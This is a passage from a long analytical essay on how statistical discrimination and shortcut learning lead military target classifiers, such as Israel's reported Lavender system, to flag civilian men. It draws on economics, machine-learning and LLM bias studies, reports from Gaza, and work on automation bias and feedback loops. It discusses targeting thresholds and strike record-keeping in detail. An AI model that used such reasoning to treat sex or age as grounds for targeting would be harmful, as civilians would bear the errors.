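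People can be treated worse because their group is harder to judge, even when its average is the same as another group's. Aigner and Cain considered employers who dislike risk and so pay less to workers whose abilities are harder to judge. They doubted that this explained much, because black workers earned perhaps 10–30% less than white workers with the same schooling, and that gap seemed too large to be a penalty for risk. In war, a commander who most feared killing civilians would hold back when the evidence was unclear, while one who most feared a bomb might attack.

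### Wrong beliefs about groups

Everything above assumes that the decision-maker knows the true averages. Aigner and Cain defended this assumption for employers by arguing that a firm that overrates white workers will overpay them and is likely to lose out to firms that judge people correctly. An army that overestimates how many men are fighters faces no such competition, and it may never find out who it killed.

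Wrong beliefs may be common even where money is at stake. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs. They then ran an online experiment that measured what employers did, what they believed and what was true.

Researchers recruited 589 people in the United States and India as "workers", who each answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw 20 profiles, which listed the worker's age, sex and country among details such as favourite film, but not the maths score. The employers stated the most they would pay to hire each worker. The researchers then picked one profile for each employer and compared the offer with a random number. If the offer was higher, the employer hired the worker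 and earned a cent for each correct answer, so employers had a financial reason to state their true maximum.

| | Americans | Indians | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wage offer, in cents | 30.7 | 32.9 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Correct answers employers expected | 32.1 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 32.1 |
| Actual correct answers | 37.0 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 35.0 |

Employers offered Indians about 2 cents more than Americans, although the Americans had done slightly better. The employers wrongly believed that Indians were better at the task, and this belief was more than enough to explain the difference in pay. Someone who compared only the wages and scores might have concluded that the employers disliked Americans.

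The researchers then told the employers the true averages and asked them to make offers for ten more workers. The extra pay for Indians fell from 2.1 cents to 1.1. But the pay gap between men and women grew from 1.1 cents to about 1.7, because the employers had underestimated how much better the men had done. Correct information reduces discrimination when people have exaggerated a difference between groups, but it can increase it when they have underestimated the difference.

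The stakes were tiny, and some of the smaller differences may mean little, since employers also offered tea drinkers half a cent more than coffee drinkers, about the same as the gap between younger and older workers. But a field experiment also points to false beliefs. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, posted content on a large online platform from accounts that differed in gender and past ratings. Users rated women's posts lower than men's when the accounts had no history, but higher after a series of good ratings. The researchers concluded that users had started with biased beliefs about women's ability.

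Such errors can begin without prejudice. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning (2020)* describes firms that estimate workers' skills from past data. When firms have few examples from a minority group, they may underestimate its workers' skills by chance. If they then hire only from the majority, they get no new data about minority workers to correct the mistake.

The share of fighters in each group in a classifier's training data affects its scores much as an employer's beliefs about a group affect hiring decisions. If that share is wrong, it can do more damage when the evidence about an individual is weak. In the invented population, 4% of military-age men are fighters. If the training data imply 12%, a man who makes the night journeys gets a score of 73% instead of 45%. With evidence 1,000 times more likely for a fighter than for a non-fighter, the same mistake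 raises his score only from 98% to 99%.

*Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025, revised June 2026) studies this interaction between false beliefs and better evidence. In its simplest example, some workers are productive and the rest produce nothing. If employers know nothing about individuals, they pay everyone according to the share they believe is productive. If they know everything, average pay reflects the true share. Similarly, if 4% of men were fighters but analysts believed 12% were, the average score for men would be 12% with no individual evidence and 4% with perfect evidence.

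Escudé and colleagues show that better data are guaranteed to reduce the importance of the group only under strict conditions, and that extra information can widen the gap between two equally skilled groups. Their model also allows a comparison between similar members of groups with different averages, such as civilian men and other civilians.

In the invented population, military-age men start with a score of 4% and everyone else with 0.1%, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. Once the model has data on who makes the night journeys, the average gap among civilians falls to about 3.2 points, but among civilians who make the journeys it rises to more than 43 points. A military that bought better sensors to rely less on age and sex might reduce their influence for most civilians but greatly increase it for the few whose behaviour looked suspicious.

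### Discrimination inside the evidence

The signal model treats errors as random, equally likely to raise or lower a person's score. But past discrimination can skew the evidence about one group in one direction. Aigner and Cain noted that unequal schooling might leave a group with fewer skills by the time its members look for work. An employer could then judge their present skills accurately and still pay them less because of that schooling.

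Discrimination can also distort the measurement. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues cite research showing that police officers were more likely to reduce the recorded speed for white drivers than for minority drivers. Records altered in this way overstate how fast minority drivers went relative to white drivers.

People may also change their behaviour because they expect unfair treatment. In another study the researchers cite, minority baseball pitchers expected umpires to discriminate against them and changed how they played, which made their measured performance worse. A civilian who expects soldiers to stop him might avoid a checkpoint or switch off his phone. Either could raise a classifier's estimate of the chance that he is a combatant, although he would be reacting to the soldiers' suspicion of men like him.

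Suppose a classifier uses the number of times soldiers have recorded a person at checkpoints. A civilian man and a civilian woman each pass through 20 times in a month, but the soldiers record men half the time and women one time in 20. He will have about ten entries and she will have about one. A model that isn't given each person's sex may treat his extra entries as a difference in behaviour. If it is given each person's sex and trained on accurate labels, it can learn that ten entries for a man mean no more than one for a woman.

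Aigner and Cain made a similar point about a test that marks one group down by a fixed amount. An employer who knows the amount can add it back, so the bias does no harm by itself. But the correction for the checkpoint data would fail if analysts had also used checkpoint entries to decide whom to label a militant, much as the NSA's analysts used travel to choose their extra couriers.

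## Why learning algorithms settle on the easiest feature

In the night-journey example, the model weighed all its evidence correctly. Age and sex affected the scores because the evidence about each person was weak. But a model can also rely on age, sex or place when its data contain better evidence, because these proxies are easier to learn.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change, because it is not what the label is meant to capture. In the signal model, strong enough evidence about a person makes the group average irrelevant, but a classifier may keep relying on a shortcut even when such evidence is available, because it may never learn to use that evidence.

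### Stars, moons and X-rays

The simplest demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to sort new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. Nothing in the training pictures could have shown that shape was the intended feature. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller.

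The usual test of a model doesn't reveal that it relies on a shortcut. Developers normally hold back test examples from the same collection as the training data, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. The NSA's test of its courier model had this weakness because all seven couriers came from the same short list.

A model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there, but it had learned little about pneumonia itself.

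A model trained on drone video could learn to recognise a district in much the same way. If most of the clips labelled as fighters came from one valley, the valley's terrain would predict the label, and the model would give farmers there high scores. No public document shows that this has happened, but it could happen wherever labels vary with the source of the data, as they did in the Phoenix file, where a suspect's recorded fate depended partly on which force had found him.

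Collecting more data often doesn't help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets contain shortcuts, many of which come from real relationships. Cows usually stand on grass, so a model can score well by detecting grass, then fail on a cow at the beach. If nearly all the fighters in an army's archive are men, adding far more footage from the same places will only make that correlation look more certain.

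### Why the simple feature wins

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The algorithm measures the network's error on some examples, adjusts every internal weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for classifiers, the strength of each example's correction depends on

|*p* − *y*|,

where *p* is the probability the network gives and *y* is the correct answer, 1 for a fighter and 0 for a civilian.

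An untrained network might give everyone a 0.5 probability of being a fighter, so the correction from each example starts at 0.5. Suppose the network quickly learns to use sex and place, and these alone raise the probability to 0.95 for most fighters. The correction from each of those examples falls to 0.05, so only a tenth of the original correction is left for learning anything harder, such as what a person is carrying. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

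In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strongly networks prefer simpler features. They built datasets in which they knew which feature was simpler, measured by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes. In one dataset, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. A network trained on the photographs alone was right 95.4% of the time.

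Four standard network designs nevertheless learned only the digit. Shuffling the photographs hardly changed the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits left the networks unable to tell the classes apart.

In another dataset, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features was right every time. The networks still used only the simple one and reached about 95% accuracy. They reached 100% when trained again without the simple feature, so they had the capacity to do better. Statistical discrimination cannot explain this result, because the networks relied on a less accurate feature when perfectly accurate ones were available.

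Shah and colleagues found that such a network stays highly confident even when several complex features contradict the simple one. If a target classifier behaved this way, a man's score could stay high while the video clearly showed him carrying a spade, and an analyst could not detect the conflict from the score alone.

It is uncertain how often real models go to this extreme. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results apply more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that such demonstrations used partly artificial data because it is hard to say what counts as a "feature" in real data.

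The type of algorithm also matters. The NSA used a random forest, which is not trained by gradient descent. Each branch of a forest considers only a few random features, so the forest uses a harder feature whenever the easy ones are not among them. A forest can still learn a shortcut, because it keeps any split that works on the training data, but it is less likely than a model trained by gradient descent to ignore the other features. It is not clear from public accounts which algorithm Lavender uses.

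### Blond men

In the best-known experiment on sex as a shortcut, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image network on 162,770 photographs of celebrities to tell blond hair from dark. Blond hair was correlated with being a woman in these photographs, and only 1,387 (0.85%) showed blond men.

The network classified 94.8% of new photographs correctly. When the researchers split the results by sex and hair colour, accuracy in the worst of the four groups was only 41.1%. Later work found the same pattern. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) identifies blond men as the group on which standard training fails, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 45% accuracy for them.

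Standard training allows this because it minimises average error:

average error = sum over groups of (group's share of the data × group's error).

A model that misclassified every blond man and classified everyone else correctly would be more than 99% accurate, so learning what distinguishes blond men from other men adds little accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same weakness in two other tasks.

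| Task | Easy feature | Rarest group in the training data | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond or dark hair | Sex | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "never" | Sentences that follow despite such a word, 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

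The hair-colour network had enough evidence, since hair is visible in a photograph. When the researchers used a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, accuracy in the worst group was 88.9%, compared with 47.8% for their best conventionally trained network. Overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have chosen the conventionally trained network, which misclassified most of the worst group.

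The network's accuracy on its training data would not have revealed the problem either. The original network classified 99.9% of the worst group's training photographs correctly, because it had memorised the exceptions without learning a rule that worked for new ones. When the researchers made memorising harder, the conventionally trained network's accuracy on that group's training photographs fell to about 40%, yet its overall accuracy on new photographs rose by a percentage point.

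Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, checked the photographs by hand and found that the sex and age labels were often wrong. Some of the "blond men" may therefore have been women. But the other training method classified 88.9% of the worst group correctly using the same labels, so wrong labels cannot explain most of the failures.

### Unarmed men near fighters

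In a war, the counterpart of a blond man might be an unarmed young man who is near fighters because he is their brother, sells them food or lives next door. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100,000 video clips, each showing one person. Fighters appear in 2,000 clips, and all of them are young men with armed companions. Another 500 clips show unarmed young civilian men near fighters, and the rest show civilians who are older, female or nowhere near any fighting.

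A model could flag every young man near armed people. It would find all 2,000 fighters, wrongly flag all 500 civilian men near them, and still be right about 99.5% of the clips. Its precision would be 80%. If the army used the same rule in a crowded town where drones filmed 5,000 such civilians for every 2,000 fighters, its precision would fall to 29%.

Biased records could hide even the original 500 errors. If officials had recorded some of these civilians as enemies after a strike, flagging men like them would lower the model's measured error.

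The arithmetic of average error applies to any model trained to minimise it, including a target classifier. The hair-colour experiment applies less fully, because the right answer was visible in every photograph. Drone video may show whether a man has a rifle, so a video model could rely on his build or his companions instead of that better evidence. Phone records contain nothing comparable, so a model that relies on travel may already be using the best evidence it has. Travel can still be a shortcut, since it may stop predicting the label in a new region, but better training could not make the model use evidence that nobody recorded.

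### What remains after deleting a field

Deleting the easy feature can make a network learn the complex ones if nothing else in the data duplicates it. This happened in Shah and colleagues' experiments, which used artificial data with no such duplicate. In real records, many items overlap, so deleting one may leave others that carry the same information.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions and that came to favor men. Removing applicants' names did not solve the problem, because the model could infer sex from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

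A California law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a police report without names, explicit mentions of race, or descriptions of skin colour. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) tested how well a model could still guess whether the arrested person was white. The study used 1,445 police reports that recorded the person's race. A language model rated each report for many kinds of clue, including addresses, clothing, vehicles and ways of speaking, and a statistical model combined the ratings into a prediction.

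The table shows the chance that the prediction would rank a random non-white person above a random white person from the same county. Guessing would give 50%.

| Clues available | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
|---|---|
| All of them | 82% |
| Those left after the deletions the law requires | 70% |
| Those left after also deleting locations, hairstyles and eye colour | 63% |
| Only the county's population, the alleged offence and basic features of the text | 53% |

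The legally required deletions removed only about two-fifths of the full report's advantage over the bottom row. Deleting locations and further physical details removed 43% of what was left. The margins of error are wide enough for neighbouring estimates to overlap slightly, and the calculation assumes that the software deletes every clue it is supposed to. But Walia and colleagues show that a list of forbidden words can miss many clues, and that an ordinary address can reveal a lot about race.

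They did not recommend deleting every clue to race, because prosecutors need some of them. A victim's exact words may suggest someone's race but also describe the crime. Movement data poses the same problem for a target classifier. The studies of phone customers found that phone habits can reveal a user's sex, but an army that deleted every habit that differs between men and women would lose much of the evidence it wanted the model to use.

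Information about sex can also be present in the data without affecting the score. Every image given to Shah and colleagues' networks contained a photograph, but the networks did not use it. Testing whether a target classifier relies on sex requires changing the features that carry that information and checking whether the scores change.

People may also make assumptions about a trait that is hidden from them. Walia and colleagues suggest that prosecutors who cannot see anyone's race may assume everyone belongs to the group they meet most often. Similarly, an analyst given a list of phones without their users' sex may picture every user as a man.

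### Threat judgements by large models

The models discussed so far learned one task from labelled examples. Armed forces are also buying large language models, which learn from very large collections of text, and often images, and can answer questions on almost any subject. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US defence contracts for such models, mainly for planning and advising commanders. It also reports 90 simulated conflicts run with three commercial models, all of which chose some civilian objects as targets. The simulations varied the region but not people's age or sex, so the evidence on those traits comes from tests about policing and security.

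Broad training does not eliminate shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues examined the 11,225 questions about images, out of 55,911, that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong. They kept 124 in which a misleading feature seemed to have caused the error, and confirmed this by generating similar images with and without that feature. In one example, a model answers that people walking with ski poles are skiing.

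All 15 models tested did worse on these 124 questions than random guessing (40.7%), although they answered 64–85% of ordinary questions correctly. The comparison exaggerates the models' weakness because the researchers picked questions that a leading model had already failed. On the newly generated images with misleading features, the best model was right about half the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

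*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models judge a face to be threatening. It showed eight models 1,505 photographs of faces and asked questions such as whether the person was likely to pose a security threat. The correct answer to nearly all the security and policing questions was "cannot tell". The models answered these questions correctly 60% of the time on average, with scores ranging from 7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

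Differences between groups were small. The share of unfavourable answers, such as "suspect" or "criminal", differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points between men and women, 2.1 points between races and 1.2 points between age groups. Khazaie and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. They warn that a small gap can still mean a large ratio between groups when unfavourable answers are rare. In their hiring questions, one model gave unfavourable answers for 1.4% of men and 0.3% of women.

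The photographs were cropped to the face and showed only people aged 25 to 65. A drone crew sees bodies, clothes and companions but hardly any faces, and may have to judge whether someone is 14 or 20. The small gaps therefore give little reassurance about military video.

The evidence on youth does not match the military stereotype. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five smaller models on personality traits. Men scored above the overall average on more than 60% of the negative traits, but people in their twenties did so on fewer than 26%. Negative traits are not the same as threat, and the results treat sex and age separately, so they do not show how the models would judge young men.

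Written descriptions make it possible to change one trait and keep everything else the same. For *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls and asked 11 models to rate, on a five-level scale, how urgently the police should respond. In one pair, a man leaves a backpack at an underground station and walks away quickly, and only one version mentions a sign that he is Muslim. The researchers ran the calls in English and Mandarin and collected 19,800 answers.

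Religious appearance had the largest effect, followed by sex and then race. These effects largely disappeared when the call made the seriousness of the incident clear. This fits the signal model, in which group averages matter most when other evidence is weak, although an obvious emergency also leaves less room on the scale for the answer to rise. Sex had a much larger effect in Mandarin, while race had a larger effect in English, so an army could not assume that a model tested in English would behave the same way with reports in another language. In several scenarios, the demographic detail changed the answer in the opposite direction to the stereotype. Guey and colleagues did not test age.

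With real video, background is a problem again. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, gave three models frames from 928 doorbell videos and asked whether someone should call the police. When the videos showed no crime, the answer was still yes 12% of the time for GPT-4, 39% for Google's Gemini and 43% for Anthropic's Claude. These models are now several generations old.

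After accounting for what happened in each video, Jain and colleagues found only weak signs that GPT-4 and Gemini were more likely to recommend the police for men, and none for Claude. Dark skin did not make any of the models significantly more likely to recommend the police. The neighbourhood's racial makeup had a larger effect. GPT-4 was about 31 percentage points less likely to recommend the police in an entirely white neighbourhood than in one with no white residents, and Gemini was about 16 points less likely. The prompts did not mention the neighbourhood, so the models must have responded to something in the images that correlated with its racial makeup, which a test that changed only the person's skin colour would have missed.

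Movement also affected the recommendations. Gemini was 32 points more likely to recommend calling the police when a person left at once or ran away than when the person waited at the door. Stealing a parcel had a smaller effect, adding 24 points. For Claude, leaving quickly lowered the chance by 16 points.

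## What happens after the score: thresholds, human checks and records of the dead

The doorbell models only recommended calling the police, and a person would still have had to make the call. A target classifier's score also has no effect until people choose a threshold, review the names above it and decide whom to attack. At this stage they can correct the model's mistakes about civilian men, add to them, or record them as successes.

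### Lowering the threshold

In this example with invented numbers, an army scores all 500,000 men and 500,000 women in a territory and gets these results at its chosen threshold.

| | Fighters | Fighters flagged | Civilians | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20,000 | 14,000 | 480,000 | 9,600 |
| Women | 500 | 50 | 499,500 | 50 |

Of the 23,700 names the model has given the army, 14,050 belong to fighters, so its precision is about 59%. It has wrongly flagged 2% of civilian men and 0.01% of civilian women. A civilian man is therefore about 200 times as likely as a civilian woman to be wrongly flagged, although men in this territory are only 40 times as likely as women to be fighters.

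The next table shows how the results might change with a higher or lower threshold. The middle row repeats the totals above.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision | Fighters among the people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,010 | 1,445 | 85% | |
| Middle | 14,050 | 9,650 | 59% | 42% |
| Low | 17,100 | 38,800 | 31% | 9% |

Precision is calculated over the whole list, so it does not show the error rate among the people added when the threshold is lowered. Lowering the threshold from middle to low adds 32,200 people, and about nine in ten of them are civilians, because the model had already flagged the people whose data most resembled a fighter's. Nearly all of the added civilians are men.

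In Gaza, the threshold changed with the demand for targets, according to Abraham's senior source B. He said superiors shouted at officers to produce more targets, and on days when nobody had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said the number of marked people "changed all the time".

An army that attacks the highest-scoring people first will also run out of them. Once the army in the example had attacked everyone above the high threshold, most of the next 14,245 people on its list would be civilians, even though the model had not changed and the 85% figure had been correct.

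B. said that the army sometimes also defined a Hamas operative more broadly. A lower threshold adds people who look less like the training examples, while a broader definition changes which answers count as correct. A police officer on the list might then no longer count as a mistake.

Individual officers could also increase the number of people being tracked. They copied names from Lavender's lists into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a marked person entered his family home. One source said he had once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. Abraham also cites a source who said that Lavender marked some minors, and that operatives were normally over 17, "but that was not a condition". If so, the officers had no firm rule about age, though they did have one about sex.

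### Twenty seconds

B. said that officers at first checked whether the system had made a mistake. Once they found it was usually right, they checked only that a suspected junior militant was a man, which they could do by listening to the person's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each person, approved dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The only remaining step was to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill.

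Short checks save a lot of labour. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check all 23,700 names in the example in about 132 hours. Researching each name for an hour would take 100 analysts about six weeks.

Another of Abraham's sources defended this trade-off, saying that a junior militant did not justify the time and that in war you accept the machine's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". B. has a point about the scoring, since grief does not change a model's weights. But people under pressure chose the threshold, and B. himself said they lowered it.

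The Israeli military rejects this description and maintains that an analyst must examine each target independently. In its statement to The Guardian, it added that its procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. The military was describing its rules, so both accounts could be accurate if the officers did not follow them in the first weeks of the war, the period they were describing.

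Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also doubt the 20-second figure. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, they write that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. They cite a December 2024 article in The Washington Post and offer no evidence of their own. Brief checks would also be compatible with commanders having accepted a confidence level, because commanders who have accepted an error rate have less reason to make anyone look for errors. One of Abraham's sources described the protocol in much this way, saying that an officer who wasn't sure the machine was right about someone went ahead because it was right often enough.

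Quick approvals have also been reported outside Israel. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book by the journalist Katrina Manson about the Pentagon's Project Maven. An officer in the book describes agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Why checking for a man adds so little

Suppose officers in the invented territory apply the same check and drop every woman from the list. They remove 50 of the 9,650 wrong flags, but also the 50 female fighters the model had found, so precision rises from 59.28% to 59.32%.

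The likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule explains why. Among flagged people, 99.6% of the fighters and 99.5% of the civilians are men, so

likelihood ratio = 0.996 / 0.995 ≈ 1.

Men are 98% of the fighters but only 49% of the civilians, so if the army knew nothing else about a person, learning that he was a man would roughly double the odds that he was a fighter. But once the model has relied on sex, or on habits that go with it, the score already includes that information. An officer who confirms that a flagged person is a man and treats this as further evidence is counting the same evidence twice.

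A check helps when it draws on information the model has not used. Suppose informants would confirm 80% of the flagged fighters and only 10% of the flagged civilians. The army would drop 8,685 of the 9,650 wrong flags, and precision would rise to 92%, but it would also drop 2,810 fighters whom the informants failed to confirm. This works only if the informants make different mistakes from the model. Informants who suspect any young man who travels a lot would wrongly confirm many of the same civilians as fighters.

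The real check in Gaza may have been slightly more useful than the one in the example, because a voice also gives some information about who is using a phone. The army assumed that no women fought, so officers treated a woman's voice as a sign that the machine had made a mistake. One of Abraham's sources said this could happen because people in Gaza changed phones constantly during the war, lost them, or gave them to a friend or a wife.

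But people also give phones to men. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a target had passed his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". Suppose 300 women and 700 men were using flagged phones that had changed hands. The check would catch the 300 women and approve the 700 men. Each woman's voice was therefore a sign that the system had probably also linked phones to the wrong men. An army that counted the women, and knew roughly how often people pass phones to women and to men, could have estimated how many such errors remained. Abraham's sources describe officers using the women's voices only to reject individual targets.

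The check did not protect women from the strikes either. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Officers usually attacked these men at home, and an intelligence officer called A. said that the others in the house would usually be women and children. When the marked man was a civilian, the strike might kill a whole family without killing a fighter. The IDF says it does not set acceptable civilian harm by category, and it denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

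### Do soldiers defer to software?

Even with more than 20 seconds, reviewers may rely too heavily on a machine's advice, a tendency known as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to test this bias directly in a military population.

In May 2025 researchers surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The people in the 2022 group were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the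 recommendation was right.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures in the second row are lower than those in the third because the second row's totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely to be misled.

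Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of these rounds. That probably exaggerates their distrust. Only about half the advice was correct, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The 45% seems to include people whose first answer was already right and so had no reason to change it.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the instructions said the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said testing was unfinished. Among the public, the two rates were almost the same. It is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but only as far as the test is good. Careful officers might have trusted Lavender because of its 90% accuracy figure, whatever that figure had measured. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier studies, which found that people make more errors of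 this kind when the automation is consistently accurate. That fits B.'s account of officers who stopped checking because Lavender was usually right.

The study cannot show that military training caused the difference between the two groups. They took the test three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task, although the estimates in the last row adjust for AI knowledge and skill. The public's practice score was barely better than guessing, which might make anyone more willing to take advice.

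A bigger obstacle to applying the results to target classifiers is that, in the easier rounds, the cadets could identify the aircraft from its visible parts. An officer with a name, a score and a recording of a man's voice has nothing comparable to look at. The cadets were also free to disagree, whereas Abraham's sources said they had to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order. Kahn and colleagues accept that if procedures call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants, the responsibility lies with senior commanders and not with an operator's bias.

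Overruling a machine can also kill civilians. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled the system.

### How the dead become evidence

After a strike, the army has to record whom it killed. If it counts unidentified men as combatants, as American officials reportedly did in 2012, its records will not show the model's errors.

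Suppose the army in the example attacks 1,000 of the flagged men, of whom about 593 are fighters and 407 are civilians. If it records them all as combatants, its files will show 1,000 correct identifications. Developers might then add these men to a training list of 2,000 confirmed fighters. Civilians would make up 14% of the new list, all of them men the classifier had already flagged. The retrained model would give higher scores to other civilians with similar data, and the army could cite its record of apparent successes as a reason to trust the model.

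Israeli sources have described records of this kind. In +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an intelligence source who accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." He added that if he had believed the brigade, he would have concluded that it had killed 200% of the Hamas operatives in its area. The article also reports that a battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, though an officer in the battalion testified that all but two were unarmed. Some of the unarmed dead may have been members of a fighting force, whom the laws of war allow soldiers to attack, but their deaths are not evidence that they were.

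The army's intelligence directorate also kept a more careful record, a database of 47,653 named people whom it considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, and sources said that a specific piece of intelligence supported each death marked as certain. An older database kept by the army's Southern Command, which did not record names, had put the number of dead militants at around 17,000 in late 2024.

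Civilians may not account for the whole difference, because the named database leaves out fighters nobody could identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. For the same reason, the data do not fully support the headline's "at least 83%". The army did not dispute the figures when +972 Magazine first asked, but three weeks later it called them incorrect. A model trained on the named deaths would probably inherit fewer mistakes than one trained on the commanders' counts.

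Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. The Intercept (2019) describes an American strike near El Buur in Somalia on 1 April 2018. The US military's Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the five were a woman and a child. A man wrongly labelled a terrorist in the same vehicle might stay in the records as one for good, because the label is harder to defend for a child. If armies mainly correct their mistakes about women and children, the corrected records will make being a man look like even stronger evidence of being a combatant.

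No public document shows that any military has retrained a target classifier on its strike records. Unit 8200's many updates to its system in May 2021 suggest that frequent retraining is practical, but they are not evidence that the unit trained on the results of strikes.

### What happened in simulated policing

Researchers have studied this kind of feedback more closely in policing, where officers patrol places where software predicts crimes will occur. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested an algorithm published by the company PredPol on drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's residents.

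By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two areas where most residents were poor and non-white had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and found that it would have sent police to black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although both groups used drugs at similar rates.

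They then added feedback by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and using the new records for the following days' predictions. The algorithm predicted with growing confidence that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

The extra crimes recorded in this simulation had happened, and officers found them because they were looking. An army that watched only men could similarly distort its training list even if it never mislabelled a civilian.

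The experiment used none of PredPol's actual predictions, as The Markup (2021) notes, so it did not show what the company's software did to Oakland. PredPol also told Mic that it does not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce those laws selectively. The 20% figure was an assumption too. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) proves that a system which learns from the crimes its own patrols discover can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhood regardless of the true crime rates. Reports from residents weaken this effect but do not remove it. An army has fewer outside reports, because relatives who insist that a dead man was a civilian may struggle to reach anyone who will change his record.

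### When suspicion changes behaviour

A belief can also become true because people respond to it. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, proved that this can happen to two groups of workers who start out identical. Workers first decide whether to invest in qualifying for a demanding job. An employer who believes few members of a group are qualified then requires a better test result from them to get the job.

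Before the test, a worker compares the cost of qualifying with

value of the job × (chance of getting it if qualified − chance if unqualified).

If the high standard shrinks this difference, fewer members of the group will think qualifying is worth it. The employer then finds, as he expected, that few of them are qualified, but his own belief caused the group to fall behind.

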